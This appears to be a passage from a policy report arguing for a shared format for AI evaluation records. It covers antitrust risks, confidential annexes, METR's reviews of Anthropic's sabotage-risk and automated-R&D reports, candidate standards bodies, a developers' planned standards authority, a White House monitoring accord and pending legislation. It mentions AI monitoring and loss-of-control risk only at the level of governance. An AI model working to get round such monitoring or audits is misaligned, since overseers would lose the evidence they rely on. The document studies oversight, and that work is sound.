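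Comparable records could also help open-weight developers sell their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on capability in September, at 60% of the price. Mozilla promotes open models, so it has a reason to emphasize this. A small, well-documented gap would still help a company competing on price. The leading closed developers have more reason to steer customers toward tests on which they are further ahead.

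Developers that release a model's weights may still withhold other information about it. Among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the transparency index, while the better-known DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A committee could therefore expect both open and closed developers to resist disclosing information about training data.

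A record that takes an engineer a week to fill in would burden a start-up of twenty people, but a company with thousands of employees would hardly notice. A large developer might even support a demanding format because it would burden smaller rivals more. Still, the amount of work can't be the main obstacle, because Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google, were among the three highest scorers on the index. Software that fills in most fields from the test log would also reduce the work.

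Nationality doesn't explain much about disclosure. DeepSeek scored 32 on the index and Alibaba 26, but the two lowest scores belonged to American companies. Governments could still make it harder for American and Chinese developers to cooperate. After the United States put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could legally share technical information with it in standards meetings. The Commerce Department changed the rules in 2020 to allow this.

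A field for training hardware would cause a similar problem. Chinese developers might not want to list American chips that fall under export controls, and American developers might not want to tell Chinese rivals how much computing power a new ability took. A committee could leave hardware out of evaluation records, since most readers don't need it to interpret a score. Chinese developers that want foreign customers would still have a reason to adopt the rest of the format, just as Japanese scanner makers paid attention to DICOM because they sold in Europe and North America.

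### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement on how to record a token limit should raise little concern.

Companies can face antitrust claims when they use a standard against a rival. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost 394 to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law. AI developers who recruited voters to make a rival's test results ineligible for comparison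 would take a similar risk.

The standards body can be liable too. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after volunteers, one of whom worked for a leading maker of boiler safety devices, used its name to cast doubt on a competitor's product. A 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that notify the government of their work and follow open, balanced procedures that allow appeals. The limit doesn't cover the companies taking part.

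The membership rules therefore matter. *Governance, Process, and Getting Things Done*, a guide for lawyers, contrasts the IETF, where anyone can participate, with organizations that restrict who may join, often because a few companies want to work together. A small group of frontier developers could probably finish a format faster, but anyone it excluded could complain that the group had written the rules for its own benefit. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also treat standards work more favorably when participation is open, the procedure is transparent and nobody is obliged to comply.

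Competitors can also use cooperation on safety to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint program on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. An AI committee would invite the same suspicion if its members agreed not to publish failure rates. A format committee would be wise to leave agreements to slow down AI development to governments, because they raise much bigger antitrust questions than agreements on field names.

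An AI committee would probably copy the DICOM committee's ban on discussing commercial topics, so its members couldn't use the meetings to organize a boycott of a developer that withheld results. The penalty needed to change the payoffs in the disclosure table would have to come from customers, courts or regulators, each acting separately.

### Answers to the secrecy objection

A developer can show a record to some people without publishing it. The EU's documentation form already gives regulators more detail than it gives customers, and evaluation records could have similar tiers. For a test of weapons knowledge, the public might see the score and the tester's name, business customers might also see the settings, and a government laboratory might see the prompts and answers. Byrne made the related argument, in the reply to Anthropic, that a good reason not to publish material isn't necessarily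 a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne asked for a confidential copy of METR's report by December 11.

Another option is a confidential annex, which a reviewer reads alongside the public document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the public version left out. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR worked from a report that relied substantially on non-public tests and a staff survey, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An annex is much more useful if the reviewer can comment on both the withheld evidence and the decision to withhold it.

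Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the public and private versions can differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it made the figure seem more certain than the company believed it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

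An auditor can also publish a summary of evidence that the public can't see. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that METR would publish its conclusions. The company said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An evaluation record could have a field for each of these disclosures, so that readers would know when a conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see.

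These arrangements are voluntary, and a developer can grant access to one evaluator and refuse another. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In December, White wrote that Anthropic looked forward to continuing its work with the UK's AI Security Institute. A regulator that relied on such access would need the legal power to demand it.

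In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises the more basic objection that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. Companies don't yet make standardized claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't help develop those methods.

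The objection is weaker for an ordinary coding test, where an auditor mainly checks that the settings and score match the log, but strong for judgments like METR's about Anthropic's research. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same access might have interpreted it differently. Until more people can see such evidence, developers could at least let two evaluators examine it separately and publish both conclusions.

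## Who could run such a committee, and what would make developers adopt its format?

Several existing organizations could bring AI developers together to write a record format, but the ACR's role in DICOM would be harder to fill. The ACR was an organized group of expert users that could tell manufacturers what it needed, and its members' hospitals could refuse to buy the manufacturers' equipment. AI has no such group, and the laws and voluntary agreements now pushing developers toward outside scrutiny don't require a common record format.

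### The missing user body

Companies that buy AI models have enough money to bargain with developers, but no organization bargains for them. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts who write or use AI standards. They note that in some industries a dominant buyer can make all its suppliers get certified, an effect named after Walmart. But banks, hospitals, law firms and software companies all buy general-purpose models, so no single buyer has that much influence, and only a few developers supply them all. A bank can also use a model without ever opening its test records, so it has less reason to demand a shared format than a hospital that dealt every day with a scanner that would not connect to its archive.

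Outside evaluators know best what a record should contain, because they work with test logs all the time. But there are few of them, and they buy almost nothing from developers, so they have little leverage as customers. Many also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and an evaluator that pressed a company too hard about its failed runs could lose that access.

Auditors have a commercial reason to want common rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. A shared format would also save an auditor with several AI clients from learning a new layout for each one. American accountants already have a professional body, the AICPA, so auditors are probably the best organized of the possible user groups. However, the companies they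 examine pay their fees, so an auditor who demands too much may lose a client. The ACR's members, by contrast, worked for the equipment makers' customers.

Government AI institutes can employ specialists and speak for the public. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that this combination suits them to standards work. The UK's institute already maintains the Inspect harness. The institutes are not large customers themselves, but other parts of their governments are. A defense or health department could write an institute's requirements into its contracts, which would give the institute the bargaining power it lacks.

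Academic researchers wrote many of the tests and formats now in use. Their societies could supply experts and perhaps money. RSNA, for example, helped pay for the first DICOM test program. IEEE, the engineers' society, has a standards arm that is working on criteria for evaluating language models, according to Roberts and Ziosi. But developers would lose little if university departments stopped buying their models.

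The most plausible substitute for the ACR is therefore a coalition. Evaluators and auditors could decide what the record must contain, and a few large buyers, including governments, could require it in their contracts. Someone would have to pay for the experts' time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to spare five.

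### Candidate conveners

The table compares seven organizations that could run the committee.

| Convener | Who takes part | Balance of interests | Speed | Legal standing | Relevant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC AI committee | Delegations from 45 countries, plus 25 observers | One vote per country | 18 to 36 months per standard | Voluntary, but laws can refer to its standards | Standards on AI terms, risk and management |
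| CEN-CENELEC AI committee | European national standards bodies | National delegations, with industry prominent | Behind schedule | Can help companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Standards for the AI Act, still in progress |
| NIST | US government staff and public commenters | NIST decides what to accept | Outline in 2025, full draft in 2026 | Cannot compel developers | Draft documentation templates |
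| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | No vote for users | Potentially fast | None | Technical reports on safety |
| MLCommons | Companies and researchers | Industry prominent | Faster than ISO | None, but has a liaison with ISO/IEC | Speed and safety tests |
| Linux Foundation | Companies and individual contributors | Depends on the project | About three years for SPDX's AI fields | None of its own | SPDX and MCP |
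| Network of government AI institutes | Governments | No vote for companies or customers | Potentially fast | Can advise governments | Joint work on testing |

The ISO/IEC committee could give a format the widest recognition. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and Anthropic and some other companies have begun to use the committee's standard for managing AI. But according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies are largely absent from the committee. These companies have no tradition of working in such committees, and their products work without a common standard.

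One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is at least as long as the fastest ISO standard takes to write. Interviewees complained that people who joined late reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, whereas anyone can read DICOM for free. A start-up would be less likely to write a converter for a format it had to pay to read.

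The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC jointly run the European committee, and the AI Act gives companies a strong incentive to follow its standards, though doing so is voluntary. A company that follows the finished standards will be able to presume that it meets the Act's matching requirements. But the committee's current work mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and the EU's Code of Practice covers general-purpose models in the meantime. Roberts and Ziosi also think it is unclear whether companies will use the European standards outside Europe.

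NIST could bring competing developers together as a neutral party, and it has already collected comments on its documentation templates. But it plans to hand its draft to other bodies, and a record format would need an organization to keep correcting errors and adding fields, as MITA has done for DICOM.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum could probably finish a format first, because its members' engineers produce the records and it has few companies to persuade. But it resembles NEMA without the ACR, a group of manufacturers with no users, so its members could agree on a format that omits the fields most likely to embarrass them.

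MLCommons has the closest experience. In MLPerf, its set of speed tests for AI hardware, competing companies submit their results with logs and a system description in a fixed format, and can review one another's submissions before publication. Rivals will evidently accept this much scrutiny when they want to advertise the results. But it is easier to agree on how fast a chip runs than on what a model can do. MLCommons also publishes its own safety tests, so makers of competing tests might worry that its format would suit those tests best.

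The Linux Foundation hosts both SPDX and the fund that runs MCP, so developers are used to working there. SPDX's contributors wrote the specification themselves, and it became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. ISO and IEC have a procedure for approving specifications from outside groups, which takes less time than developing a standard from scratch. The drawback is that companies supply much of the foundation's money and many of its contributors. Users would have a guaranteed vote only if the project's charter gave them one.

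If government institutes ran the committee, the choice of member countries would matter. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rates three possible groups on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A group of like-minded countries that signed a 2024 Seoul declaration on AI safety scores high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group as broad as the ISO/IEC committee scores low on responsiveness and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group that includes both the United States and China scores high on expertise and medium on responsiveness and legitimacy.

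These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but wider participation does slow the process. The paper recommends the broadest group, which is also the slowest, for interface standards, the category closest to a record format. The institutes would also need developers' help, because much of the information in a record comes from inside the companies.

No candidate combines speed, votes for users and legal force, so it would make sense to divide the work. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar division, in which faster organizations write detailed specifications and the formal standards bodies set more general rules. MLCommons or a Linux Foundation project could write and maintain the format, with votes reserved for evaluators, auditors and buyers. That organization could submit the format to ISO/IEC once developers were using it. This is roughly what happened with DICOM, which had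 been in use for years before ISO published its own edition.

### The developers' planned authority

OpenAI announced on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its proposed name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

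李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's AI center already does some testing, though some planners doubted that the center had enough resources.

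*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled their planned authority on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes largely from the law. Most firms that deal in securities with the public have to join it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI authority would have no such supervisor, and its planners had not decided who could or must join.

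An authority that accredits auditors could spread a format quickly by requiring every accredited auditor to use it. But the companies under audit would then have a say in who may audit them. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who might have little part in writing its rules.

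The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, although they had not yet approached everyone on it. An evaluator's advice would probably improve a format, but the developers could ignore it. The ACR's representatives, by contrast, were members of the joint committee.

### Contracts and insurance

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that let products work together from standards that limit harm to other people. Companies usually adopt the first kind without much prompting, because compatible products sell better. They tend to adopt the second kind only when the law, customers or their reputation gives them a reason. An evaluation record has elements of both, because developers gain from a common layout but need outside pressure to fill it in honestly.

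A large customer can apply that pressure without a new law, as the VA did with scanners. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards, but it did not set a common file format.

An agency could go further by requiring a valid record for every test score in a supplier's bid. This would be easy to enforce, because software could reject a bid with missing fields, but it would cover only the scores a developer chose to advertise. To see less flattering results, the agency would have to specify which tests it wanted and how many times the supplier should run them. A small company could not insist on this by itself, but it could copy the agency's wording and ask for the same records.

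Insurance works less directly. An insurer that covers a company against mistakes by its AI system needs to estimate how often the system will fail. It could charge less if the company supplied complete test records, and the company would then ask its model developer for them. For example, a 5% discount on a $200,000 annual premium would save the company $10,000. That would easily pay for records that software produces automatically, but perhaps not for new tests.

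Insurers cannot set such a discount sensibly until they know which test results predict claims. To learn this, they must match claims to records from many customers, so the records have to exist before the discount. A frontier developer may also be rich enough to bear many losses itself, so insurance is more likely to influence the companies that use models than those that train them, at least at first.

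Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an early product that could support this kind of insurance. The AICPA has partnered with AIUC, a start-up that combines AI standards, audits and insurance, to offer an accountant's examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A common format would suit these quarterly tests because the customer needs to know whether a changed score reflects a change in the agent or in the test.

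### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent board committee should oversee all this work and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

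*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to some dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

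Neither the four layers nor the dated commitments include a record format. The standards due in January are internal to each company and apply to its own controls, so the six companies could each write a different set. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could propose a format there. But the accord gives outside evaluators and customers no stated role in those meetings.

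The audits may also create less demand for a common record than their name suggests, because the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls work rather than check a published test score. An auditor might confirm that a company tests every model for hacking ability without asking whether another company could read the results. Test records would matter more if the auditor also had to decide whether the tests were good enough to detect a dangerous model.

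Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer might hire a demanding evaluator, while another might hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow task, and both would have kept the promise. Desai heads a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

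A record format could make this difference visible, though not remove it. The record could have fields for who did the audit, what other business the auditor had with the developer, and which controls the auditor examined or left out. Desai wants auditors to disclose most of this anyway. If every auditor put these facts in the same fields, a customer could see at once that one audit covered twenty controls and another only three.

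### California and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

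SB 53 doesn't name a record format either. Developers can comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card, so they can keep publishing prose reports. But each large developer must also publish a safety framework describing how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A recognized record format would give developers something specific to cite, and critics could ask why a company had not adopted it.

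Three federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

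An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act came closest to addressing documentation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version included model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size. Public summaries of the bills describe what developers would have to do or disclose but don't mention a common record format.

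The regulator would probably need a format soon after it opened. If it had to compare evaluations from several companies, it would either write its own format or use an existing one. A committee that finished early could therefore influence the law without lobbying for a particular bill. The risk is that Congress takes years to act, or doesn't act at all. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

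Lawmakers could also require developers to submit complete, machine-readable records and let the regulator recognize suitable formats, instead of fixing one format in the statute. The regulator could then accept a new edition of a format without an amendment to the statute. The EU similarly treats compliance with an approved standard as evidence of compliance with the law.

### Is it too early for a standard?

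Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should work on established problems rather than try to standardize the frontier of AI, and should leave new testing methods to industry groups and government institutes. Their reasons are that models change quickly, researchers have not settled how to test them, and consensus takes time. Someone who proposed an ISO standard when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 could expect it between March 2028 and September 2029, while OpenAI had an updated Astra model within about two months.

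The other view is that a committee can agree early on a minimal format and revise it often. People can agree to record a test's name, the model, the harness, the settings and the score without agreeing that the test is good. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards also listed shared testing practices among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardization, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*. The plan listed methods for explaining a model's inner workings among the topics that needed more research.

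Roberts and Ziosi's evidence is only partly relevant to this proposal. They studied standards for fairness in language models, where countries disagree about the goal itself. One interviewee noted that a rule of thumb American employers use to detect discrimination would be illegal to apply in the UK. A field for the number of attempts raises no such problem, but their argument applies fully to a field for "dangerous capability", because defining it would require agreement that researchers still lack.

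DICOM's history partly supports each side. The 1985 cable became obsolete during the committee's first ten years, much as Roberts and Ziosi would predict for a standard written during rapid change, but the labeled data elements survived. If the committee had standardized only the labels at first, it would have had less to replace.

A thin format can still fail. The physicists' tape format of 1982 never became the common format for medical images, probably because it was too limited for hospitals that wanted to connect their equipment rather than exchange tapes. An AI format might fail in the same way if it recorded a score but left out the settings that a buyer or evaluator needed to interpret it.

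The DICOM committee took ten years, but AI developers should need much less time. Their files already travel over the internet, so they don't have to wait for a common network, and existing projects have tested much of the vocabulary. The slower part may be getting developers to supply information, and a better file format does little to help with that.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed that date. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they would need to comply. Those standards cover difficult subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, so a list of test settings should take much less time. But a law that depends on a committee's document can be delayed if the committee hasn't finished it, so a regulator should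 be able to accept records in an interim format while the committee works.

Frequent revision matters as much as an early start. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can begin sooner. On that schedule, a format published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would have been due for its first routine revision in 2026. An AI committee would need to work at closer to the DICOM committee's pace of several editions a year, at least for ordinary additions.

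Frequent revisions would force every leaderboard, regulator and auditor to keep updating its software. A rule that new editions may add fields but never change the meaning of old ones would reduce that work. Software written for the first edition could then still find the model and the score in a record made under the tenth.

On balance, the case for starting now is stronger for ordinary test runs, with one model, a fixed set of questions and a known scoring method, than for tests in which many agents work together for hours. Testers are still finding out which details affect the results of these multi-agent tests. The committee could publish the fields for those tests as a trial, as DICOM's procedures allow for new supplements, and put them to a vote only after several evaluators had used them.
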